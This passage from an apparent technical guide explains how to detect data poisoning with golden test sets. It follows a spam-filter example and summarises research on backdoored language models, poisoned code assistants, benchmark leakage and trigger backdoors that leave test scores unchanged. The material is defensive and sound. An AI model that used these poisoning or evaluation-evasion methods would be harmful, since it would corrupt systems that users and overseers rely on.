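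Results on language models vary greatly with the method. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers adapted language models to 5,000 instructions, 5% of which they had poisoned so that a short trigger changed the tone of the answer. They then took prompts that set off the bad behaviour and used each method to rank the training examples. Methods based on ordinary gradients consistently did badly because the poisoned examples looked so much like the clean ones. The researchers' own method, which uses the model's internal representations of the texts, ranked almost every poisoned example above the clean ones. The result is impressive, but they were testing their own method on an attack with a fixed trigger, and they started from prompts known to activate it. A golden dataset supplies such a prompt only if one of its examples fails.

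The team also has to decide what it wants to explain. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) treats this choice as critical. One of its tests uses a backdoor that works only when the trigger appears in a certain context, and the training data also includes harmless examples with the same trigger in other contexts. A good method should find the poison without flagging the harmless examples. The spam team has a similar problem with real invoices that users honestly reported as "not spam". If it deletes these along with the false reports, the next filter may block real invoices.

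Poison forensics combines attribution with a step-by-step search. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which traces malicious suggestions from programming assistants, describes it as grouping the training files by estimated influence, removing groups that show no connection with the bad output, and repeating this until only the responsible files are left. Batches that arrive on different days but have the same effect should end up in the same group, so the method may work where halving by date fails. NIST recommends poison forensics as an extra layer of defence, for use after someone has detected an attack.

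An attacker might also try to shift the blame. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research rarely considers participants who manipulate attribution scores while the model keeps working well. It is therefore safer to treat any list of suspect examples as a lead and check it by removing them and retraining.

*TraceGuard* (2026) offers a good design for that final test. It compared a model trained without the suspected examples to one trained without the same number of randomly chosen examples. It ran this comparison with three seeds, using the same settings and seed for both models each time. If removing 1,400 suspect messages restores the invoice score and removing 1,400 random ones doesn't, the suspects caused the drop, because the loss of data alone can't explain the recovery.

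### Mistake or attack?

Confirming the cause of a drop doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. A labeller who misunderstood a rule can produce the same wrong labels as a fraudster, and the model learns the same thing from both. To tell them apart, the team has to look at where the examples came from.

Wrong labels from one employee across many kinds of bill suggest a misunderstanding, while wrong labels from 3,000 accounts opened in the same week, on invoices that name the same few bank accounts, suggest a campaign. Random mistakes should send some real invoices to the spam folder as well as let fake ones through, but fraudsters profit only when fake ones get through. The right response depends on the cause, because new instructions will stop an honest labeller's mistakes, but a fraudster will try again with other accounts.

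### Choosing a response

The team usually has to act before it knows the cause. OWASP lists six possible responses to a fall in performance but leaves the choice between them to the team. For a spam filter and similar systems, they might fit as follows:

| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Investigate the cause | After every alarm, and on its own if the candidate is not yet in use |
| Carry on for now | The drop is small and temporary, and the team knows an innocent cause |
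| Go back to an earlier version | The faulty model is in use, and an earlier one still does well on the slice |
| Restrict use | The damage is confined to inputs that the system can recognise |
| Add oversight | The inputs at risk are few enough for people to check |
| Switch the system off | Errors are dangerous and no trusted version exists |

If the release gate catches the drop before launch, nobody receives the extra fake invoices. OWASP therefore recommends testing after every training run and again before release. It also recommends periodic tests during operation if the team can't accept the remaining risk that someone has tampered with the model. If one of these later tests finds a drop, the model may have been doing harm since the previous test.

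Carrying on despite the drop is a poor choice if the team suspects an attack. The attacker knows which messages get through and can send more of them, so the harm can be greater than an average loss of two points suggests.

Going back to an earlier version of the filter is often the quickest remedy. That version may miss this month's new scams, so the team should test it on current examples before restoring it. After a slow attack, last week's version may be damaged too, so the team can score all its saved versions on the same golden dataset and pick the latest one from before the decline.

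Restoring the model leaves the false reports in the data pool. If they stay there, the next monthly retraining will teach the filter the same mistake. The team also has to set aside the suspect batches and limit or block the accounts that supplied them.

Instead of fully returning to the old filter, the company could use it only for messages that mention a payment and let the new filter handle the rest. This works if the poisoning affects only invoices. If it also affects fake delivery notices, which the golden dataset may not contain, those will still get through.

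Oversight means people or separate rules check the model's decisions. A firm with 50 incoming invoices a day could have someone confirm the bank details on each. A mail provider with millions of customers can't do this by hand, but it could show a warning above every message that asks for payment. OWASP warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many mostly harmless requests stop checking them properly.

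Switching the system off makes little sense for a spam filter, because every fake invoice would then reach the inbox. It makes more sense for a face-recognition lock that opens for strangers, since people can go back to using keys.

For a lasting repair, the team removes the poisoned examples, retrains the model, and runs the whole golden dataset again in case the removal damaged something else. If full retraining costs too much, the team can try unlearning. The defence in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* adjusts the trained model to increase its error on the identified poisoned examples, which reverses what it learnt from them. This defence treats only the examples the team has found, and the adjusted model must pass the release gate like any other candidate.

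### What official guidance says about performance tests

According to OWASP, frequent testing against a suitable dataset is an effective way to detect lasting changes from data poisoning, except for backdoors.

NIST is more cautious. It says that performance figures normally reveal general poisoning, but that finding the poisoning in testing may be less desirable than preventing it during training. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and suggests controlling access to the training data, cleaning and validating the data, recording its origin, and considering training methods that limit the effect of any one example. Omitting performance tests is reasonable if the test is an overall score, but it overlooks what a team can learn from scoring well-chosen slices of the test data.

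The newest guidance is an international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October 2026. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on the standard, it covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, with about a page on each threat's consequences and how to detect and reduce it. That leaves little room for details such as slice sizes or alarm thresholds. According to the same commentary, the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks from outside and largely leaves out bugs, design flaws and malicious insiders. A team trying to explain a drop in its scores needs to consider all three.

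## Protecting and updating the set

A sound golden dataset can become misleading over time. Someone may alter it, its examples may leak into the training data, or the model's inputs may change until the set no longer resembles them.

### Tampering

An attacker who can change both the training data and the golden dataset can make a poisoned model pass. Suppose an employee working with the fraudsters relabels the 13 fake invoices that the new spam filter lets through as "not spam". The new filter then gets all 20 right, which is higher than the 19 the team recorded for the old filter last month. Running the old filter again on the changed dataset would expose the relabeling. If it originally caught 12 of those 13 invoices, its score would fall from 19 to 8.

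OWASP warns that test results may be untrustworthy if attackers can manipulate both the model and the test data. It suggests storing the test data apart from the training data and the models. A team can do this in four steps:

1. Keep the set in its own storage, with an owner who does not train models.
2. Give training staff read-only access at most. If a separate service runs the test and returns the results, they don't need the files at all.
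3. Record a cryptographic hash of each file and check it before every run.
4. Log each change, with the date, the old and new labels, the reason, and the names of the person who made it and the person who approved it.

If someone changes a single label, the file's hash no longer matches the recorded one, so the team knows that the file has changed. But comparing hashes won't detect labels that were already wrong when the hash was recorded.

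The hashes also need separate storage, because someone who can edit both the labels and the hashes can make them match again. The team also has to check the hashes, which people often neglect. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image collections distributed as lists of web addresses with names or captions. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have poisoned 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections. Only two of the ten collections came with hashes, and for each of those, only one of the six most popular download programs checked them.

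Harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also change its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A golden dataset is small enough for the team to store copies of the pictures instead of links, and any mismatch in those copies should then be investigated.

A dishonest or hacked maintainer can still publish wrong labels with matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of each collection's addresses, labels and hashes, like the public logs of website security certificates. Outsiders could then spot wrong labels, or a maintainer who gives different people different versions. A company's internal log can serve the same purpose if somebody reads it. That reader would notice, for example, if one person made thirteen label changes in one afternoon, all on fake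 invoices.

### Leakage

A leak makes a drop look smaller than it is, because the model still passes on the examples it has memorised. Suppose the training data contains correctly labelled copies of 30% of a slice, and the model always gets these right. Poisoning lowers its accuracy on unseen inputs of the same kind from 95% to 45%. The team measures:

before: 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 95% = 96.5%

after: 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 45% = 61.5%

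If the model has memorised a share *m* of the slice, the measured drop is 1 − *m* times the real one. With 30% of the slice memorised, a real drop of 50 percentage points shows up as 35, and a slice of 100 examples detects no more than a slice of 70 with no leaked examples.

A leak does more harm if it happens after the team has trained the baseline. Suppose 90% of the slice gets into the candidate's training data. The poisoned candidate memorises those examples, so it scores 100% on them and 45% on the rest, or 94.5% overall. The baseline scores 95%, and a fall of half a point would pass almost any release gate.

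The golden set can leak into the training data even without an attacker. Someone may copy it into a shared folder from which a program collects training data, or the team may try to fix the filter by training it on the fake invoices it missed. The filter will then probably catch those invoices when tested next month, whether or not it has learnt to recognise others. It is better to collect different fake invoices for training.

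The team should repeat its search for copies before every training run, because new data keeps arriving. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which reports an audit of a well-known programming test, recommends password-protecting test sets posted online and adding a canary string to each file. A canary string is a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and keep it out of their training data. It works only if the people who collect the data look for it, and an attacker can delete it.

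To check for memorisation, the team can collect a fresh batch of the same kind of input. If the filter recognises 96% of the golden invoices but only 80% of the fresh ones, the golden ones may have been in its training data. The fresh batch may also be harder, so the team should run both batches through a model that predates any possible leak.

### Repeated use

A team can also fit a model to the golden dataset without training on it. If developers try 50 settings and keep the one that scores best on the dataset, they partly select for luck on those examples.

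Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half the examples were training data and half were a holdout (test) set. A simulated analyst kept only the numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

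At a release gate, developers can get the same effect by retraining a blocked candidate until it passes. If one in five poisoned runs passes by chance, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten runs will pass. Retraining with new seeds is a good way to look for the cause of a drop, but the team shouldn't release a run just because it passed. The log should include every attempt, so that reviewers can see any failures that came before a pass.

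Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout. Developers can use the training data freely, but a program called Thresholdout controls access to the holdout set:

1. The developers submit a model, and the program calculates its score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a limit, which the program varies slightly at random, it reports only the training score. The developers learn that the model has not overfitted, meaning that it does about as well on the holdout set as on the training data, and little else.
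3. If the difference is larger, the program reports the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program reveals very little about the holdout set, which limits how far the developers can adapt their models to it. In the experiment with random labels, it prevented the false 63%, although its reported scores could be off by up to 4 points. When 20 of the numbers did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

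The method allows a huge number of tests as long as few of the models overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, points out that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout set's size. For a golden dataset of one or two thousand examples, the amount of data needed is a more serious limit. With a budget of ten, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof requires about 55 million examples for 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within 5 points of the truth. They do not intend the proof's values for direct use, and their experiment worked with a holdout set of 10,000 and looser settings, but the guarantee does not cover those settings. It also assumes that the examples are independent random draws, whereas a team chooses golden examples deliberately.

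Thresholdout also hides information that a team needs to detect poisoning. The paired test depends on the result for each example, and investigators have to read the messages that the filter newly gets wrong. A drop smaller than the limit might never appear.

SparseValidate, a simpler method from the same paper, is closer to a release gate. It answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model reaches a certain accuracy, and limits both the number of questions and the number of failures. A team can apply the idea by splitting its set into an open part, which developers may study as often as they like, and a closed part, which only the gate uses. The gate normally reports only a pass or a fail. If it blocks a candidate and investigators read the failed messages, those messages move to the open part and new ones replace them in the closed part.

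### Updating the examples

A golden set goes out of date even if nobody tampers with it. Fraudsters may switch from fake invoices to fake delivery notices, and a payment service they used to imitate may close, so the team has to add new kinds of input and retire those that no longer occur. Retired examples should go into an archive, and the team should still test the filter on them a few times a year, because fraudsters can revive an old scam once filters are no longer trained on it.

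Each change creates a new version of the set, and scores from different versions are not comparable. Suppose the team replaces half of its fake invoices, and the new ones happen to be easier to recognise. During an overlap period, it runs the same two frozen filters on both versions:

| Fake invoices caught | Old version of the set | New version of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline filter | 88% | 94% |
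| Candidate filter | 82% | 89% |

The candidate is worse than the baseline on both versions of the set, by 6 points on the old and 5 on the new. A team that compared the baseline's old score with the candidate's new one would instead see a gain of one point, from 88% to 89%. The overlap also shows how much the set itself changes scores, since the baseline gains 6 points on the new version without any change to the filter. To keep making these comparisons, the team has to store its old models in a form that still runs.

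Comparing a candidate with the baseline may not reveal poisoning on a new slice at first. If fake delivery notices appeared only last month, the baseline may catch just 30% of them, and a poisoned candidate that also catches 30% will show no drop. Until a trusted model does well on the slice, a fixed minimum score is more useful than a comparison.

### User reports as a source

Users often notice new scams first, so their reports are a useful source of new examples. But attackers can submit false reports, as spammers did with Gmail's "not spam" reports. If the company automatically added reported messages to its golden dataset with the users' labels, false reports could soon make up half of the fake-invoice slice, and the slice could then no longer show a drop in performance on fake invoices.

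People should therefore use a report only to help choose which message to examine, and they should label that message blind, like any other, before adding it to the set.

Even when every label is correct, an attacker can influence the set by sending many reports, because reports affect which messages the team examines. The fraudsters might report hundreds of crude fake invoices that any filter would catch. If 350 of these join a slice of 150 convincing ones, a filter's score on the slice falls by only 30 points, instead of 100, when it starts to miss every convincing invoice. The team can limit how many examples come from any group of accounts and score crude and convincing invoices separately.

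A waiting period also helps. Carlini and colleagues studied the copies of Wikipedia that many developers use as training data. Wikipedia makes these copies on a predictable schedule, so a vandal can edit an article just before it is copied. Editors may undo the damage within minutes, but the damage stays in the copy. Carlini and colleagues recommend holding each copy back for a while, then applying corrections from trusted moderators. They estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%.

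A mail company could hold reported messages for a few weeks, and it may have closed the fraudsters' accounts by then. The wait is less useful if nobody reviews the messages in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers could turn to articles that few people edit, or to languages with fewer moderators. A spam team would have the same weakness if none of its members read Polish.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

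SWE-bench Verified shows how label errors and leakage can make a carefully checked set unreliable. It tests whether AI models can repair software, using 500 problems drawn from real faults in 12 public programming projects. A model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and automated tests check its solution. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection, with three people checking each one.

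In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team checked any fault that they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
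| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", but the description doesn't include that name. A programmer who solves the problem correctly but picks another name fails the tests.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that one of its models, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. But it amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of all 500. That is well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI had also described the error rate as relatively low, but by September 2026 it rated the test "Flawed".

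The faults mattered more as models improved. By the time of the audit, the best model's score had reached 80.9%, which leaves about 96 failures, and the 82 faulty problems could account for most of them. This is a good reason to audit a golden dataset again when scores approach 100%, even if the first check was thorough.

OpenAI also tested for leakage by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorised. The leak probably occurred because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training.

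The two defects made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled from the project's release history that the setting existed. On such problems, a model that remembers the project can score higher than a model that is better at programming.

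The automated tests also accept some poor solutions. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed solutions that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them.

Two kinds of problem in this set would be useless to a company looking for poisoning, because neither could show a drop in performance. A model that had memorised a problem could still solve it after an attack, and a model that failed a faulty problem before the attack would also fail it afterwards.

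Both the examples and the scoring software need version numbers. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on the problems and raised the limits on how much text they can process. Scores rose significantly, although the problems were the same. Epoch AI gave the new set-up a new version number, retested key models and left older results out of its default chart. Epoch AI also notes that developers had used different numbers of problems, such as 477 for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500, which could change a score by 3.2 points at most and probably much less.

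### Secrecy and outside checks

OpenAI recommends investing in tests that experts write privately, because public material is likely to leak into training data. Keeping the golden dataset secret also makes it harder to plan an attack around it. An attacker who can read the set can choose a target it doesn't cover, such as invoices in Polish. The attacker could also train a model on the poisoned data, test it on the golden dataset, and adjust the attack until it no longer changes the score.

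Keeping a golden dataset secret also prevents outsiders from correcting it. METR could ask maintainers to review solutions to SWE-bench problems, and Northcutt and colleagues could find thousands of doubtful labels in well-known test sets, because the problems, projects and test sets are public. If a mail company hides its golden dataset, nobody outside will notice a wrong label or a missing language, and customers can't check the company's claim that a filter passed. OWASP advises developers to withhold technical details that help attackers but to tell users about a system's expected accuracy and remaining risks, and it lets each organisation decide how to balance the two.

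The company can keep the examples secret and still allow some checks. An outside auditor can read the whole set under a confidentiality agreement and repeat the test. If the company publishes a hash of each version when it first uses that version, the auditor can later confirm that the examples haven't changed since. The company can also publish retired examples, as long as no near-copies remain in use. Outsiders can then check these for wrong labels, which gives some idea of how carefully the rest are labelled.

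Secrecy matters more when the attacker is willing to switch targets. Fraudsters who send fake invoices gain little from learning that the company tests for fake invoices, because they need those messages to get through. An attacker who wants to get any kind of scam past the filter gains much more, because a list of the slices shows which kinds the company doesn't test.

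## Poisoning that leaves the score unchanged

Backdoors and attacks on a single input usually leave a golden dataset's score unchanged, because the set almost never contains the trigger or the target input. This is true even if the set is perfectly labeled and perfectly protected.

### Attacks on a single input

Suppose fraudsters want one kind of message to reach the inbox, and it makes up one message in 100,000. The chance that a random set of 2,000 messages includes at least one of them is

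1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

If one message in 100,000 is of the targeted kind, a golden set needs about 300,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A provider that handles ten million messages a day still receives about 100 of them daily, so even a rare target can be profitable. If the target is a message that nobody has sent yet, such as a rival contractor's next bid, a golden set built from past mail can't include it.

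Including one such message by luck wouldn't help much either. One new error in 2,000 lowers the score by only 0.05 points, and the paired test doesn't raise an alarm for fewer than five new errors. The team would notice the error only if it had made that message a must-pass item.

An attack on one input may also damage the model's answers to others, which would give the team something to find. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured this damage for an attack of their own called StingRay. The attacker in their experiments can't choose the labels of the poisoned examples, and wants every other input to keep its normal answer. They tried the attack on four systems:

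| Task | Attacks | Poisoned examples per attack | Successful attacks | Performance afterwards (1 = unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 1,717 | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | 1,932 | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Predicting which organisations will suffer a data breach | 2,002 | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |

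(Performance means accuracy for the photographs. For the other tasks it means the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a system finds with the share of its alarms that are right.)

The success rates depend heavily on what the attacker knows and controls, and the figures above assume an attacker who knows everything about the system. When attackers knew only 20% or 60% of the features that the app detector examines, at most 12% of their attacks succeeded. In the data-breach task, the success rate was 63% for attackers who could change many of the inputs' features and 5% for those who could change few.

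A golden dataset might detect the attack with the 0.97 ratio through its damage to other images, even without containing the target. The image classifier started with an accuracy of 78%, so it lost about 2.3 points, or 47 right answers in a golden dataset of 2,000. If ordinary churn turned another 100 answers wrong and 100 right, the paired test would count 147 losses and 100 gains, with a *p*-value of about 0.002, which would raise an alarm in a test of the whole set. The loss is also many times larger than the training-run noise that Jordan, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues, measured on the same photographs, though with other networks. The other three ratios indicate less damage to detect, and Suciu and colleagues expect that an attacker willing to use more poisoned images could reduce the damage in the image task too.

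They also tested whether defenders could find the poisoned examples. RONI, which discards training examples that make small trial models worse, repaired none of the attacks on the two systems where it could run. Each poisoned example does very little harm by itself, and only the whole group changes the answer. The researchers then wrote a version that knows which input the model got wrong and measures only the effect on that input:

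| Task | Repaired by RONI | Repaired by the version that knows the target | Performance after that repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | not practical | not practical | – |
| Android apps | 0% | 15% | 0.98 |
| Software flaws | 0% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Data breaches | timed out | 20% | 0.96 |

Knowing the target helped somewhat, but in the software-flaw task the repair reduced the system's performance by a third. For the photographs, either method would have required training more than 50,000 classifiers for each threshold tested.

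The zeros are weaker evidence against RONI than they appear. RONI often timed out on the Android data, so the researchers tested the defences on only 97 successful attacks out of roughly 860. Their version also had no trusted examples for measuring harm, which a team with a golden dataset would have. Trusted examples probably wouldn't have changed the result much, because they wouldn't have included the target either.

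A third defence trained separate models on data from different periods and used their votes to identify suspicious examples. It repaired 55% of the data-breach attacks but lowered performance to 0.91. On the Android data, it rejected every training example.

The version of RONI that is given the target could still be useful after an incident. If a customer complains that the filter blocked a bid, the team knows which message to investigate, even though no golden example has failed.

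### Backdoors

A larger golden dataset is somewhat more likely to include a rare kind of input, but it does almost nothing to help detect a backdoor, because 200,000 examples without the trigger are no more likely to expose it than 2,000 are. The exceptions are clumsy backdoors that also damage answers to clean inputs, as with Dahme's truck recordings.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a backdoor with plain label-flipping under the same conditions. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of two collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), and trained three simple kinds of classifier. To flip labels, they gave randomly chosen training images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of the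 chosen images and labelled them all as one class.

With 5% of the training images poisoned, the results were:

| Images | Classifier | Accuracy lost to flipped labels | Accuracy lost to the backdoor | Backdoor's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 2.4 points | none (gained 0.05) | 98.6% |
| Digits | Linear support vector machine | 2.75 points | 0.7 points | 99.6% |
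| Digits | Random forest | 0.55 points | none (gained 0.05) | 100% |
| Clothes | Logistic regression | 1.9 points | 0.65 points | 96.7% |
| Clothes | Linear support vector machine | 5.15 points | 0.5 points | 99.3% |
| Clothes | Random forest | 0.7 points | none | 99.2% |

A gain of 0.05 percentage points is one more correct image out of 2,000. A team that relied on the test score would have had no reason to hold back these classifiers, although they gave the attacker's chosen label to nearly every image with the white square.

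The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks in the table. General poisoning can also escape notice if the model is robust to it, though it then does little harm. Flipped labels barely hurt the random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. Even with 20% of the labels wrong, it lost at most 0.75 points, or 15 images.

The backdoor visibly lowered the score once, when 20% of the clothes images were poisoned. The support vector machine lost 3.3 points, or 66 images, the largest loss from a backdoor in the study. The paired test would detect this net loss unless about 1,500 of the 2,000 results had changed. But the attacker had no reason to poison that many images, because poisoning 5% already gave a success rate above 99%.

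Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so small differences between the rows mean little. They also flipped labels at random across all classes, so the study does not show how visible a targeted label attack would be. The models were much simpler than modern neural networks, and the trigger was easy to see.

Backdoors in neural networks can be equally hard to detect from the score. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) put a small patch on some training images and retrained two networks with different amounts of poison. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images stayed between 93.3% and 94.1%, whether they poisoned none of the images or 1% of them. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, it stayed between 96.8% and 97.9%. With 1% poisoned, the backdoors worked on practically every image that carried the patch. Clean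 accuracy was sometimes higher with poison than without, as one would expect if the differences were only noise.

### How much success varies between targets

A single-input attack that would go unnoticed may still fail. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that average success rates hide large differences between targets. They took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and tried to make a network misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. The attacker knew the network and its training method, and could make tiny changes to 500 training images (1% of the total). They ran eight trials of each of the 900 attacks.

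The average success rate was 79%. But 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of their trials.

The researchers looked for a way to predict which targets are vulnerable without running an attack. Their main measure is the share of correct answers that a photograph gets during clean training. They trained 100 networks with different starting values and checked every network's answer after each of 40 passes through the data:

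stability = correct answers / (100 networks × 40 passes)

A photograph's "ergodic prediction accuracy" is close to 1 if the networks classify it correctly early in training and keep doing so. The score is lower if their answer keeps changing, and a small disturbance during training should then be enough to change the final answer.

The average attack success rate was 47% for the 50 most stable planes and 94% for the 50 least stable. The network's confidence at the end of training could not replace stability as a predictor of attack success. In one comparison, both groups of photographs had an average confidence above 99.8%, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time against the stable group and 91% of the time against the less stable one.

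Stability made more difference when the attacker poisoned fewer images. Dogs were easy targets with 1% of the training images poisoned, whatever their stability. With 0.1% poisoned, the success rate was 26% for stable dogs and 66% for unstable ones.

The measure works best at the extremes. Among 200 planes chosen at random, its correlation with the success rate was only −0.14 for the main attack and −0.51 for another. It failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, with the main attack succeeding more often against the most stable photographs than against the least stable. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks hadn't learnt those classes well enough for their predictions during training to be informative.

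A second measure needs only a trained model. It calculates how far the model's internal numbers must be moved, in a single step towards the wrong answer, before the model gives that answer. A larger step should mean a harder target. The calculation takes about a second per photograph for all nine wrong classes, and it can show which wrong answer would be easiest for an attacker to produce. It is not fully reliable either, because for cats and horses the wrong class with the highest attack success rate needed a larger step than the one with the lowest, though in one case only slightly.

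These results suggest a conflict in choosing must-pass items for a golden dataset. The examples that every trusted retraining gets right are likely among the hardest for an attacker to change. Less stable examples are more sensitive to poisoning, but they also produce more false alarms. A sensible compromise is to keep stable examples as must-pass items and put the others in ordinary slices. The team can also get stability scores from the retrainings it uses to measure noise, if it records the answers after each pass.

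The scores could also help with inputs outside the set. A variant of the stability measure needs no trusted label, because it counts how often the networks give their most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. The mail company could calculate this variant for important incoming messages and have a person check those with low scores. But the company would need to keep many trained filters, and a high score would not rule out an attack.

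### A test for effective attacks

Esfandiari and colleagues make the stronger claim that any effective attack with a trigger is detectable. Their conformal separability test compares the outputs that are plausible under two models for the same input, with one model trained on data that the team knows to be clean and the other on the suspect data.

The test first measures how badly each possible label fits the input according to a model. It converts this into a *p*-value, which is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels at least as badly. A *p*-value near zero means that the label would be very unusual for this input. The test then works as follows:

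1. Calculate both models' *p*-values for every label.
2. Keep the smaller of the two values for each label.
3. Take the largest of these.
4. Flag the input if the result is no higher than a set limit, because no label is then plausible to both models.

With a limit of 0.05, a fake invoice that contains a trigger might give these values:

| Label | Model trained on clean data | Model trained on suspect data | Smaller value |
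|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Not spam | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

The largest value in the last column is 0.02, so the test flags the message. For an ordinary message, the same label would be plausible under both models, and the largest value would be well above 0.05.

The claim that every effective attack is detectable depends on the definition of "effective". For a limit *r*, an attack is effective on an input with the trigger if three conditions hold:

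- With clean data, the attacker's label has a *p*-value below *r*, and below that of the right label.
- With poisoned data, the attacker's label has a *p*-value above *r*.
- With poisoned data, every other label has a *p*-value of at most *r*.

The clean model then rejects the attacker's label, and the poisoned model rejects all the others. No label is plausible under both models, so the test must flag the input. This result follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack, and it doesn't cover attacks that fall short of that definition. If the poisoned filter rated "not spam" at 0.70 and "spam" at 0.10, the fake invoice would still reach the inbox, but the attack would not count as effective at a limit of 0.05 because the rating for "spam" is above the limit.

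The harder part of the proof is to show that clean data would rarely produce the same disagreement. Each model finds the right label plausible with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is the limit. If the two datasets are independent, both do so with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)². The chance that the models share no plausible label is therefore at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)²

which is 9.75% for a limit of 0.05. Independence is a doubtful assumption when this month's training data includes most of last month's, but it matters little here. Without it, the chance is still at most 2*ε*, or 10%.

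Esfandiari and colleagues treat this figure as a limit on missed attacks. The calculation, however, concerns two clean datasets, so it limits false alarms.

The proof also assumes that the clean data are "exchangeable", meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely. Mail doesn't satisfy this well, because new scams appear and old ones die out. A filter trained on last year's clean mail could classify a new kind of message differently from this year's filter, even if nobody has poisoned messages of that kind.

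In the experiments, the researchers tested 500 patched images and 500 clean ones that neither model had trained on. With a limit of 0.05, they got these results:

| Images | Share poisoned | Backdoor's success rate | Patched images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
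| Traffic signs | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 100.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

(The smallest share is a single CIFAR-10 image per pass, but the researchers chose new images for each of 200 passes, so the network saw many more in total.)

The test missed few images when the backdoor worked well. It also did well against an attack that targeted a single image and used no trigger. That attack succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts. With a limit of 0.15, the test missed 9% of the poisoned cases and raised false alarms for 3% of the clean ones.

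The test would still find nothing on a golden dataset of clean examples, because both models would give their normal answers. The researchers ran it on images that carried the patch, or on the target image itself. A team would have to run it on the inputs that might be affected, such as new training examples or live mail. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a million messages a day would produce 4,000 false alarms.

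The test also needs enough clean data to train a whole model. The researchers used clean versions of the full training sets, and they don't know how much smaller a clean set could be and still work. For a mail company, a trusted snapshot of old training data would be a better source than a golden dataset of one or two thousand messages.

### Adding near neighbours of likely targets

A team that can guess the targets can extend the golden dataset to cover some single-input attacks. When Suciu and colleagues investigated the loss of accuracy on photographs, they found that the network was also wrongly giving the attacker's label to other images similar to the target. This supports Barreno and colleagues' suggestion that a test set should include variants of known attacks and similar points.

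For the rival contractor's bid, the team could collect earlier bids from the same firm and write new ones with the same names, products and style. People have to label each variant, because a changed detail can change the right answer.

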